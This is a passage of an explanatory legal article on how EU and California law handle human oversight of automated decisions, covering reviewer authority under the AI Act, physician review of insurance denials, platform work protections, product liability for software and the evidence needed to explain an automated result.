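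The split between provider and deployer matters because an overseer needs both software that lets them reject a result and an employer that allows them to do so. Article 14 requires the software to provide that control, and Article 26 requires the employer to choose someone with the authority to use it. Neither article protects the overseer's decision from being reversed afterwards. If a recruiter sets aside a ranking and a manager restores it, the wrong applicant may still get the job even though the recruiter has used every power in the table.

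The Act comes closer to a real veto for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database to identify a face in a crowd. The deployer can't act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it, so either of them can block a false match by refusing to confirm it. But two people comparing the same blurred photograph may both be fooled. Uber's rule, which also required two people to agree, illustrates that the number of signatures is weak evidence of scrutiny. The two-person rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

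Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| High-risk rules apply from | Systems covered | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Systems used for purposes that the Act lists as high-risk | Hiring, credit scoring, access to public benefits, biometric identification |
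| 2 August 2028 | AI that is part of a product already covered by EU safety law | Safety components of lifts and toys |

Until Article 26 applies, courts will not rule on how much authority it requires. The GDPR already applies, so the delay doesn't allow employers to fire people by algorithm.

### Final calls reserved to people

Some laws avoid arguments about human involvement by requiring a person to make a particular decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, does this for health insurers that use software to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and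 individual circumstances.

The law also restricts the software's role earlier in the process. A tool can't base its determination solely on data about a group of patients, and state regulators can inspect it. An insurer would break the rule on group data if it judged medical necessity using an estimate based only on how long similar patients had stayed in a nursing home. State law has limited reach, however, because Medicare Advantage plans such as Frances Walter's fall mainly under federal rules.

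SB 1120 lets insurers automate approvals, because it requires a professional only for a denial, delay or change. This makes sense if the main danger is that a patient goes without care. It also lets an insurer save money by reviewing approvals less, while the number of denials is still limited by how many its physicians can examine, provided they do examine them.

In September 2026 California enacted a law against letting AI alone decide to fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025. It would have prohibited employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. If an employer relied primarily on such a system, the bill would have required a human reviewer to gather and consider other relevant information.

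Suppose software lists 40 warehouse workers for dismissal because they are slow, and a manager confirms the list in two minutes. Under a ban on AI-only decisions, the employer will say that the manager decided. A worker would then need the employer's records to meet the burden of proving that the manager's part was symbolic. Under a duty to gather other information, the worker would only have to show that the manager never looked at the accident report explaining why one of the 40 had slowed down.

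The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a digital platform. This rule covers temporary suspensions like those in the Uber case, and a platform can't use a contract or the driver's consent to justify automating them.

### Authority without time

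Even when the law reserves a decision for a person, that person's review can become a formality. In 2023 ProPublica reported that physicians at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had used software to help deny over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If it is accurate, a licensed physician with the authority to overrule the software approved every denial.

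Nobody could read a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so a physician working at that speed would violate SB 1120's requirement to consider it. But the law sets no minimum review time and no limit on caseload. The patient sees a signed letter, and only someone with access to the insurer's logs can tell how long the physician spent.

The AI Act has the same weakness. Article 26 requires "necessary support" for overseers but also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. An employer could train a recruiter thoroughly, give them written authority to override any ranking, and then assign them 300 rankings a day. A court might find this support inadequate, but the recruiter can't know that in advance. Neither oversight article protects an overseer whose employer punishes them for overriding too often.

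The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to provide enough staff to oversee their automated systems effectively, and to give those staff the authority to override decisions. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing that job. These protections come closest to giving a reviewer a practical veto, but they cover only platform work, so the directive doesn't protect a reviewer who does nearly identical work at a bank or an insurer. They also depend on how each country implements and enforces them, and what counts as enough staff is open to dispute.

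### Who pays when a wrong result causes harm

The Uber fine doesn't compensate the company's drivers. Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, and the organisation escapes liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. According to Euronext, the Swiss digital-rights group PersonalData.io is preparing a class action for drivers.

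The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers injuries and property damage caused by defective products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI software, as a product. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

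Under the directive, a manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the product wasn't defective when it left the manufacturer's control. It can't use that defence if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while it still controlled the software. A company that substantially modifies somebody else's product can become liable as its manufacturer.

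Many harms from automated decisions fall outside the directive.

| What goes wrong | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Software in an infusion pump sets a fatal dose | Yes, as death or injury |
| A faulty update destroys someone's family photographs | Yes, as loss of data not used for professional purposes |
| The same update destroys a company's accounts | No, because the data is professional |
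| A wrong credit score leads a bank to refuse a loan | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A hiring filter discriminates against women | No, though discrimination law may apply |

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but abandoned it in 2025. Someone who loses a job or a loan therefore has to rely on the GDPR, discrimination law or national rules on contracts and negligence.

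Adding a human reviewer doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Suppose a nurse confirms the pump's fatal dose because the screen shows no warning. Under the directive, the manufacturer can't pay less just because someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. This removes one reason to use a reviewer to absorb blame for the system's failures. The hospital may still be liable for the nurse's mistake under national law, and the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the compensation from the hospital.

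### Duties without evidence

Anyone who sues over an automated result needs evidence of how the system produced it, but the organisation legally required to explain the result often doesn't have that evidence. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies connecting their software to an outside AI service often record its inputs and outputs. They may not record the model version, the documents it retrieved, the thresholds in use or the processing applied afterwards. If the supplier has since replaced the model, it may be impossible to reproduce the disputed result.

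*SCHUFA* made the company that calculates the score answerable for it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU court added that people must receive an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company may be unable to give that account if it kept no record of how it used the data. If it claims trade secrecy, it has to hand the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests.

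The Product Liability Directive puts some of the consequences of missing evidence on the defendant. If a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The defendant can try to rebut either presumption.

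It is hard for a manufacturer to explain a failure when its product is built around someone else's model. Suppose a small company sells a medical app that relies on a large AI laboratory's language model. A patient is harmed and sues the app company, which has the patient's question and the app's answer but no record of which version of the model produced it. The laboratory may have that record, and may also be liable if a defect in its model caused the harm. The app company still has to answer the claim, and may lose because it can't show what went wrong.

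Its best protection is a contract, signed before the app goes on sale, that requires the supplier to record versions and settings and hand them over on request. The AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs won't be enough. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise, but an injured person normally has three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive. The three years run from when the person knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable.
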